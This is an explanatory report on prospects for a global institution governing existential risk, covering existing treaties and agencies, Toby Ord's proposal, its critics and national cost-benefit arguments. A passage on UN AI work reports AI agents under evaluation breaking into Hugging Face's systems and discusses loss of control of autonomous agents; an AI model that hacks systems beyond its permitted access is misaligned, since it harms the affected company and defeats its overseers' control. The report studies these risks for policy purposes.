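# Prospects for a new international institution for existential risk under great-power competition

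## What a global body for existential risk would do, and what exists now

A global body for existential risk is a proposed international institution with authority to lower the chance that humanity dies out or suffers a permanent collapse, and to keep that chance low. The philosopher Toby Ord, among others, has argued for one. No such body exists. Separate treaties and agencies deal with nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and other dangers, mostly with little power over their member states, and the countries whose consent matters most, above all the United States and China, are rivals. People who agree that the danger is serious therefore disagree about what to do first. Some would build the global body now, while others would begin with national laws, narrow agreements between rivals, or winning the competition.

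### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a worldwide collapse that humanity could never reverse. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, settle on much the same wording after comparing several others. The usual example is a nuclear war in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight, harvests fail around the world, and the survivors never rebuild. It is doubtful that they would never rebuild, but the definition requires only that it be possible. Ord's definition is wider and includes anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Governments are unlikely to let an international body decide which regimes fit that description, so the narrower definition is more practical for a mandate.

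A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, set the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani point out that this figure is arbitrary, but it is common in the field. Covid-19, with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all, fell far short of the threshold. The 1918 influenza also fell short, killing 5.4% of the people then alive on the highest estimate. The Black Death is the clearest example of an event that exceeded the threshold.

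Risk estimates can vary enormously with the definition used. Mani and a co-author have put the chance of a civilisation-threatening volcanic eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, while Ord puts the risk from volcanoes at 1 in 10,000. Much of the gap arises because Ord counts only eruptions that would permanently end humanity's prospects, which are far rarer than those that threaten civilisation.

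Existential security is a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. A constant risk of 1% per century leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred centuries (0.99 to the power of 100). In Ord's example of success, the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe then settles at about 90%. People want a permanent institution because a treaty that lapses after ten years lowers the risk only for those ten years.

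A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country, whether or not it helped to pay. Deflecting an asteroid is a pure example, since a mission by one space agency would also protect countries that have none. Such goods invite free-riding, where a state enjoys the benefit but lets others pay. Sundaram and Mani cite an argument that reducing global catastrophic risk as a whole is also a global public good, and that the people who stand to gain the most are future generations, who cannot yet pay or vote.

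Verification is checking that another party keeps its promises. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear plants have not diverted material to weapons.

Strategic competition is sustained rivalry in which great powers judge each step by how it changes their position relative to one another. Suppose a joint limit on some dangerous line of AI research would make both the United States and China safer. Under strategic competition, either government would still refuse the limit if it expected stopping to weaken its position more than the other's.

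### Six degrees of authority

An international body's mandate can range from a duty to publish reports to a power to punish. The levels below run from weakest to strongest, and each requires a state to give up something more.

1. Assessing risks. The body gathers evidence and publishes a judgement, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does about every five years. A state gives up some money and data, and the chance to play down the danger without contradiction.
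2. Hosting talks. The body gives governments a standing place to negotiate, as the annual UN climate conferences do. A state gives up the comfort of silence, because others can now see it stay away or block a proposal.
3. Setting standards. The body writes rules that states should carry into their own law and practice. A state gives up its free hand in domestic policy, though if nobody checks, it can quietly fall short.
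4. Inspecting. The body sends people or instruments to see whether a state is doing what it promised. A state gives up secrecy. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory does nothing forbidden also learns a good deal about what it does do, and a rival would like to know that too.
5. Licensing or forbidding. The body decides whether a state, or a company inside it, may go ahead at all. A state gives up the decision itself.
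6. Enforcing. The body imposes a cost on a state that breaks the rules: lost trade, sanctions or, in the last resort, force. A state gives up the last word.

Strong buy-in, meaning firm and lasting consent to be bound, starts to matter roughly when an institution begins inspecting governments' facilities. A government can join a scientific panel and ignore its findings with few consequences, but admitting foreign inspectors to a weapons laboratory would force it to make changes there.

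In practice, institutions do not move through these degrees in order. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapon, which is high on the scale, but no one is responsible for inspecting its members.

### Who governs each danger today

| Danger | Main bodies | Place on the scale | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | IAEA; UN Security Council | Inspecting (civil nuclear activity); enforcing, through the Council | IAEA regular budget for 2026: €442.1 million |
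| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention and its support unit | Forbidding, by treaty, without inspection | Three staff in 2019 |
| Pandemics | World Health Organization (WHO) | Setting standards | – |
| AI | A new UN scientific panel and a new UN dialogue among governments | Assessing; hosting talks | – |
| Asteroids | International Asteroid Warning Network; Space Mission Planning Advisory Group | Assessing; hosting talks | – |
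| Climate | IPCC; UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement | Assessing; hosting talks; setting standards, with each state choosing its own pledge | – |

Of the specialised agencies discussed here, the IAEA has the most authority, but its inspectors look at civil nuclear activity, while the governments and militaries of nuclear-armed states decide about arsenals. It also depends on its members' contributions, so a state can weaken it by not paying, without leaving the treaty or objecting to inspections. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* set out total resources of €759 million for 2026, with no cash growth in the regular budget. By June 2026 the agency was close to running out of money. The European Union's statement to the *Board of Governors* (2026) expressed alarm at the director general's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and noted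 that more than half of the members had not paid their contributions.

The ban on biological weapons has much less institutional support than the ban on chemical weapons, although the two have a common origin. In 2019, by Rhodes and Kemp's count, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and no inspections. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the convention's meetings, wrote in August 2026 that the convention still lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but also that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared. That record counts in the convention's favour, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hidden programme could go undetected without inspections. The states now working on reform ended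 their latest session on 21 August 2026 with a brief procedural report.

The WHO's International Health Regulations legally bind states, but the advice the WHO issues after declaring an international emergency is only a recommendation, and no one enforces the duty to prepare. Sundaram and Mani quote one assessment that many countries applied the regulations only in part, did not know them well enough "or deliberately ignored them". During Covid-19, governments acted more or less independently, each imposing its own closures and travel bans.

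Asteroids are an exception, because a body with almost no authority seems to work. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that appeared to have a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth, which crossed the warning network's threshold. Its members shared data with governments and arranged more observations, and by April 2025 they had ruled the danger out. The network didn't have to inspect or compel anyone, because no state gains from an impact and telescope readings reveal no military secrets. Pathogen research and advanced AI differ on both counts, so the asteroid network is a poor guide to how much authority a body would need to manage those dangers.

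Climate policy shows that even excellent scientific assessment does not produce enough action when countries' obligations are soft. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) describes national pledges under the Paris Agreement as far below what the science requires. It also reports that countries have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of environmental and development targets they have agreed. The foundation blames weak enforcement and fragmentation more than a shortage of rules.

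### The gaps, and the missing centre

Rhodes and Kemp have made the fullest attempt to survey the existing institutions. They wrote their study in 2019 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for the Global Challenges Foundation, and published it in January 2020. It covers eight hazards: AI; asteroid impact; pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare; climate change; solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight); nuclear warfare; super-volcanic eruptions; and risks as yet unknown. It also covers two "drivers", inequality and ecological collapse, which make societies more fragile. For each hazard, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the regime complex, meaning all the institutions that deal with the issue, including treaties, expert networks and campaign groups. They then listed what those institutions cover and what they leave out.

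They found many rules on nuclear war, climate and disease, often of doubtful effect, and few on other risks. Even in these three areas, the rules cover the worst cases less well. Climate treaties deal with average warming and have no mechanism for a sudden tipping point. Nuclear treaties have cut arsenals, but not to a level that would avoid a nuclear winter, and almost nobody has planned how to feed the world after one. They found almost no international law on AI, and none that dealt directly with the development of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that matches people across the board. A 2017 survey they cite found 45 projects trying to build such systems, 15 of which were directly involved in safety research.

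International attention does not match the level of risk either. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand years. Asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a planning group, but no global organisation has a mandate for volcanoes.

Rhodes and Kemp call their survey representative, not exhaustive, and they graded the gaps by their own judgement. Its AI pages predate almost everything governments have done on the subject. A risk without a treaty may also still be managed, since most preparation for disasters happens inside states. But their central finding does not depend on these details. No body has the power to coordinate the response to global catastrophic risks, or even to look ahead for them, so none covers existential risk as a whole. The UN's disaster-risk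 office comes nearest in name, but it concentrates on natural disasters of ordinary size. A 2012 proposal for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed.

Rhodes and Kemp responded to this with modest recommendations rather than a call for a powerful new institution. The recommendations, printed in full in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), are to find policies that address several risks at once, study how drivers and hazards interact, explore "tail risk treaties" that would tighten quickly when warning signs appear, look for places where acting on one risk worsens another, and build up the UN's capacity for foresight. Rhodes and Kemp also say a body to coordinate across the UN system could be useful if actions on different risks turn out to conflict. On the scale above, these proposals amount to assessing risks and hosting talks. The UN would have to do even this while shrinking. Its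 regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion and, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, largely follows a plan to cut resources by 15% and staff posts by almost 19%.

### The Security Council veto

UN enforcement depends on the fifteen-member Security Council, which has five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five can defeat it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but it may vote on sanctions or force, so each of the five can block punishment of itself. Each can also block the removal of the veto, because all five must ratify any change to the UN Charter. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the veto's effect. Sundaram and Mani note that the Council has enforced the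 treaty's limits on other countries but never the duty to disarm, which falls on the same five states. Complaints about biological weapons also go to the Council. Russia lodged the first in 2022, over its allegations against Ukraine and the United States, and the Council rejected its draft resolution for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. The United States could have vetoed the resolution even if the evidence had been good.

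The Security Council veto cannot block penalties that treaty members apply themselves. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members. Rhodes and Kemp credit this rule and the protocol's enforcement mechanism for much of its success. A body for existential risk could use similar trade restrictions without the Security Council's approval. They would put pressure on a small country that wanted access to advanced chips or laboratory equipment, but much less on a great power that makes its own.

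## The case for creating a global body now

People who want a global body built soon argue that humanity would probably survive the existential risk it faces this century, but probably not the same risk over many centuries, unless governments reduce it and keep it low. Toby Ord made this argument in an essay in *A new uncertainty complex* (2022), the first chapter of the UN Development Programme's Human Development Report. In a comment published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he said that the UN already engaged a good deal with single dangers, such as nuclear weapons, but less with existential risk as a whole.

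### What Ord thinks the body needs

Ord compares the task to fire safety. Governments have to put out the fires already burning, such as the threat of nuclear war, but they also need fire brigades and fire codes so that new technologies don't start others. Governments can learn from most disasters, as when investigators study a plane crash to make later aircraft safer. Nobody could do this after an extinction, so the precautions have to work every time.

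He thinks an institution that could manage this would need foresight, trust, the ability to coordinate states, and strong, lasting buy-in.

Foresight means seeing dangers early enough to avoid them or prepare for them. Ord wants the body to use the best forecasting methods, and he points to progress in producing well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events forecast at 10% happen about one time in ten. These methods are hard to apply to extinction because there are no past human extinctions to check forecasts against. The body could test its forecasters on smaller events, such as laboratory leaks, nuclear false alarms or AI systems escaping from a test, but someone who predicts laboratory leaks well might still be badly wrong about the chance that one of them ends civilisation.

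The body would need the trust of the public and of elites in many countries. Ord suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tries to report the state of the science neutrally and openly, with input from all nations.

Every country wants to avoid extinction, but coordination is difficult because the burden of avoiding it falls unevenly. A limit on training the largest AI systems, for example, would burden the United States and China heavily and Barbados hardly at all. The body would have to find terms that all of them could accept.

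Ord is least hopeful about buy-in from states. They will not easily give up that much freedom to decide for themselves, so he thinks strong buy-in must exist before the idea of such an institution can make any progress. He says there isn't enough now, but it might grow over years or decades, or arrive quickly after a global crisis, as consent to the UN did after the Second World War.

Ord gives a reason to want a global body, but by his own account the conditions for it don't yet exist. The best answer is to treat "now" as the time to start drafting and negotiating. Diplomats need years to design an institution, so having a text ready would help if consent arrives suddenly. Proposing a body may also help consent grow, since governments have to form a view on a proposal that other governments make to them.

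Ord compares the drafting to writing a constitution, which limits what later generations can do and gives them a procedure for changing the limits. He takes national constitutions as proof that people can build constraints that last for hundreds of years. The American constitution has lasted that long, but Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), found that constitutions last about 19 years on average. A national constitution also has courts and police behind it, and a global body would start without either. So the comparison shows that very long-lived institutions are possible, but that most attempts at them fail.

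### What waiting costs

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level in every later century, the chance of survival would be about 58% over three centuries, or (5/6)³, and 16% over ten. It would fall below 50% after about 380 years.

These numbers depend heavily on assuming a constant risk. Ord's one in six is one person's judgement about one century, and nobody has good evidence that the next nine will resemble it. Technology could greatly increase the risk, or better defences could reduce it without a global body. His figure also uses his wide definition of existential risk, so an estimate for extinction and irreversible collapse alone would be lower. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 90%.

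Assuming constant risk also makes the danger of a short delay look small. A risk of one in six per century is about 1.8% per decade. Even a perfect body that removed all existential risk on the day it opened would raise humanity's chance of survival by only 1.8 percentage points if it opened this year instead of ten years from now. If haste led to a design more likely to collapse or to fall under the control of a single state, opening sooner could easily do more harm than good.

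The case for hurrying is stronger if much of the risk lies in the near future. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, which is most of his total. If all of that risk fell within the next thirty years, waiting thirty years would expose humanity to the full 10% from AI. If risk were instead constant over time, the same wait would mean an exposure of about 5% from all dangers combined. The case for starting immediately therefore depends mostly on AI, while long-run risk is the reason to make the body permanent.

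### Proposals from weak to strong

Ord's essay contains no draft charter, but others have made more concrete proposals. Broadly, those that cover every existential risk would require states to give up little authority, and only those limited to AI would require them to give up a lot.

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017) was written by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues for the Finnish foreign ministry. It recommends that countries develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, plan and rehearse for severe engineered pandemics, and build international support for reducing existential risk, for instance through UN General Assembly resolutions. Most of these proposals involve assessing risks and hosting talks, although the geoengineering rules would set standards.

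A 2021 proposal for a UN Office of Strategic Threats would go a little further by creating a permanent office for the subject. As part of the UN Secretariat, the office would work for the Secretary-General. It could collect evidence, warn governments and bring them together, but it would have no power to bind member states.

A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, such as the one governments have now set up for AI, has even less formal power because it only assesses evidence. Its value depends on whether governments accept its findings as a common starting point.

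The AI treaties that campaigners drafted or urged in 2025 and 2026 are far stronger. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Under their text, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, less than developers had used for the leading models of 2023. Owners of all but small clusters of advanced AI chips would have to register them and accept monitoring. The parties would track chips to detect cheating, and they would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

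Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and Ord likewise concedes that buy-in is lacking. Scher and colleagues also accept that technical progress could undermine the scheme. If researchers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computing, a cap on computing would become less effective, and the parties would have to keep lowering it.

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges them not to wait for another warning shot. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, outlines a twenty-year ban and an international commission to limit computing power. ControlAI works mainly by persuading national legislators. By December 2025, more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its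 call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, a much milder commitment than a worldwide ban.

Ord's body would be both broad and strong, unlike any of these proposals, and that combination is hard for governments to accept. An AI treaty can list what it forbids, so a government can work out what it would lose by signing. Joining a body with power over existential risk in general would mean consenting in advance to prohibitions nobody has thought of yet. The closest existing example is the Security Council, which can act on any threat to peace, and the great powers accepted that breadth only with a veto.

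### What the UN has built for AI

AI is the field where governments have most recently started to create new global institutions, so it gives the best indication of how much they will accept now. An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* how the advisory body's report led to both. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed a panel to the advisory body, so they are an interested party.

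The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions, on 26 August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found that capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also noted how concentrated the industry is. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

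Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres gave them four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion of AI governance. That is progress on inclusion, but such a dialogue can't impose binding obligations.

In September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but noted that a local failure could spread across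 borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If the panel is right, this is a better argument for an international body than any estimate of extinction risk, because it depends on something that has already happened.

It is less clear that the panel has the trust Ord asks for. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that member states appoint the experts from a shortlist the Secretary-General draws up, and that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. Members warned against relying on AI companies' assessments of their own products, then relied heavily on evidence from those companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none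 of this proves anyone has captured the panel. They also note that the IPCC has its own problem, since governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. That approval lets governments water the findings down but also makes the findings harder for them to disown later, so the AI panel may end up more independent than the IPCC but easier to ignore.

On 21 September, the day the panel announced its brief, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene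 states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, which it does not specify. The institution's powers would range from hosting talks to something close to inspection, but would stop well short of licensing.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Several news reports said 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and another signatory was the Commission's president. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

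Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would also prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, but InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) explains that he left the form open so that governments wary of the UN could still join. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown in AI development. Both choices made signing easier but left the hard questions for later negotiations. Governments that signed have agreed to explore an institution, but they have not consented to be bound by one.

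During the rest of that week at the General Assembly, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017, Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI*. Guterres called for "responsible pacing". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The number of speeches is a poor measure of consent, because mentioning AI commits a government to nothing and the country with the most computing power rejected international governance.

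In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. This condition resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and it might have more force against a great power than most trade measures do. American AI companies want European customers, so a European rule could reach them even if Washington never signed.

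Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes Guterres's speech, in which he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". At the close he made a more modest request, calling on member states to begin discussions, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, he wants the framework to include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of the most advanced models.

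Gill said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres was not assuming a single model for every country. Most of the framework would therefore set standards that each state applies for itself. The oversight could go further, but the term may mean anything from an annual review to inspectors inside AI companies, and governments have not yet started to choose among these options.

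Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries test AI systems themselves, but the declaration names no donors. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea at three meetings in 2027: a second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 in Manchester in December.

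### Would one body hold too much power?

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object to the idea of existential security in *Existential Security: Safeguarding Humanity or Globalising Power?* (2023). When people treat a danger as a threat to the survival of all humanity, extraordinary measures start to look justified. Scholars of international relations call this macrosecuritization. Humanity has no government, so the states that are already strongest are the most likely to take these measures in its name. Suppose a global body decided that runaway warming threatened human survival and authorised a few rich countries to begin solar geoengineering. If the cooling weakened the monsoon, it would harm farmers in South Asia who had almost no say in the decision.

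Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are more concerned with who defines the danger. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a small and unrepresentative group of researchers has built contested moral views into the study of existential risk. On some definitions, people who lived contentedly for a million years but never developed very advanced technology would count as victims of an existential catastrophe, which most people would find strange. Anyone can dispute such a definition while it stays in academic journals, but a body with power to license or forbid would turn it into rules.

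The body could also become a danger itself. Ord himself lists permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and an institution strong enough to stop any state from building a weapon might also be able to rule every state.

Careful drafting answers some of these objections. If the mandate covered only extinction and irreversible collapse, the body would not judge whether humanity is living up to its potential, and most of Cremer and Kemp's complaint about definitions would no longer apply. The drafters could also divide the powers, as national constitutions do, so that the scientists who assess a danger don't decide what to do about it. But neither step addresses Hobson and Corry's worry, because the body would have to rely on powerful states for any force it used, and those states would have the most influence over when to use it.

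A better reply is that power over these dangers is already concentrated. Two countries hold 90% of the computing power in the panel's figures, and a handful of states hold all the nuclear weapons. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Mottley complained that small states often have no say over rules that affect them. She wants an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and she wants her government to be able to switch off a system it has bought. Without international rules, a country like hers has little chance of getting either. A body with broad membership and modest powers would probably spread power more widely than it is now. Hobson and Corry's worry still applies to a body with enforcement powers.

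The Alternative Global, a network that covers social movements, replied to Ord in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* that trust has to grow from communities, and that political elites and bodies like the IPCC cannot generate it. This is a fair criticism of a body that only diplomats would recognise. But community networks can't count warheads or inspect data centres, so they could more easily give an institution legitimacy than replace it.

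### One body or several?

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no single institution is likely to govern AI. They expect a regime complex, in which different bodies handle different tasks. If they are right about one technology, a single institution should be even less likely to govern existential risk as a whole.

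The practical case for specialised bodies is strong because checking compliance is different work for each danger, and putting all the inspectors under one director would not make them better at it. An IAEA inspector weighs and measures nuclear material, which is scarce and easy to detect. An inspector at a biology laboratory has to judge what the staff intend, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. An inspector at an AI company has to examine software and records of chip use.

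When one specialised body fails, the others can also keep working. In 2026 the IAEA nearly ran out of money, but the asteroid network carried on as before. If a single body had covered both, one large state could have weakened both by withholding its contribution. Rivals can also join one body without joining the rest, so a dispute about AI need not stop them from sharing asteroid data.

The main argument for creating a global body now is that existing specialised bodies leave large gaps. No organisation covers volcanoes, and some dangers fall between two bodies. Stubb said that people using AI to make biological weapons was one of the three AI dangers that worried him most, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the UN's AI panel has no mandate over laboratories. An unknown future technology will have no body until governments notice it and negotiate a body for it, which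 could take a decade or more.

This reply justifies a smaller institution than Ord's. To spot a danger that falls between two agencies, or one that nobody covers yet, a central office needs good analysts and the right to put a subject on governments' agenda, but not inspectors or the power to forbid activities. Specialised bodies could hold those stronger powers, each over its own danger, and states could consent to one body at a time. But the central office would depend on governments to act on its warnings, and they would have to do so every time to meet Ord's demand that risk stay low forever.

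Specialised treaties are also slow, which is a problem for anyone who wants a global body, because AI is moving fast. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told reporters that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks the European Union and the American government could hold developers to account today by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer hacking. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination in September. But he called on each country separately to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause serious harm, halt the most dangerous lines of development, and exclude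 companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. A government with a large market could adopt any of these measures without waiting for a treaty.

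## The case for starting with national policy

People who would start with national policy think every government already has a reason to act alone that its own taxpayers would accept. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would also kill most of a country's own citizens, so protecting them justifies far more than governments now spend, even if no other country contributes and the government ignores the benefits to future generations.

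### What protection is worth to one country

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States using cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to major regulations. The method puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people will typically pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people will together pay $7 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

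1. The risk. Shulman and Thornley count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's 10% for AI over the next hundred years with his 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. One American's share of it. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so such an event would kill at least five people in nine. An American alive today therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
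3. The cost of acting. The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They add up to about $320 billion over the decade, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.
4. The lives saved. They judge that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points, which across 330 million people comes to 181,500 lives on average.
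5. The value of those lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

So the package passes a cost-benefit test, even on assumptions that Shulman and Thornley chose to make passing difficult. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that estimate, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

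The weak point is the 0.1 in step 4. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Nobody can check that claim. The package would still break even at 0.062 points, but the result also depends on Ord's risk estimates. If they are ten times too high, the package would have to remove more than a third of the whole risk to pay for itself, which is hard to believe.

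About $300 billion of the $320 billion package goes on pandemics. If the risk from engineered pandemics is 3% per century, or about 0.3% per decade, this spending has to remove about 15% of that risk to break even. The nuclear and AI measures cost only about $20 billion, so they would pay for themselves by cutting the risk by 1 in 32,000. The pandemic measures would also help against ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost per year. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century, so this part of the case doesn't rely on guesses about events that have never happened.

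Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. In a country of 340 million people, it would save 34,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $340 billion to that country alone, so its government would be right to spend up to that amount whatever other countries did. But the money would make no difference in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, which makes the spending difficult to defend at an election.

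Shulman and Thornley accept that politicians have little incentive to push for such measures, and the American record after Covid-19 supports this. The Biden administration's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 contained only about $2 billion of new spending to prevent future pandemics, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion when it rewrote a larger bill. This is a problem for the national view, because Congress didn't provide the money even though Americans would have been the main beneficiaries, no rival had to agree, and more than a million Americans had just died.

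### What national programmes have done

The United States has gone furthest in ordering its officials to study existential risk. In December 2022, Congress passed a version of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. It also ordered a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and a drill to test it.

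Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, published the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, in October 2024. It covered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, super-volcanoes, sudden climate change and AI, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. The Act required a government to assess all these dangers together, which no UN body has a mandate to do. But the assessment can reduce risk only if someone funds the measures it points to, and the Act didn't provide that money.

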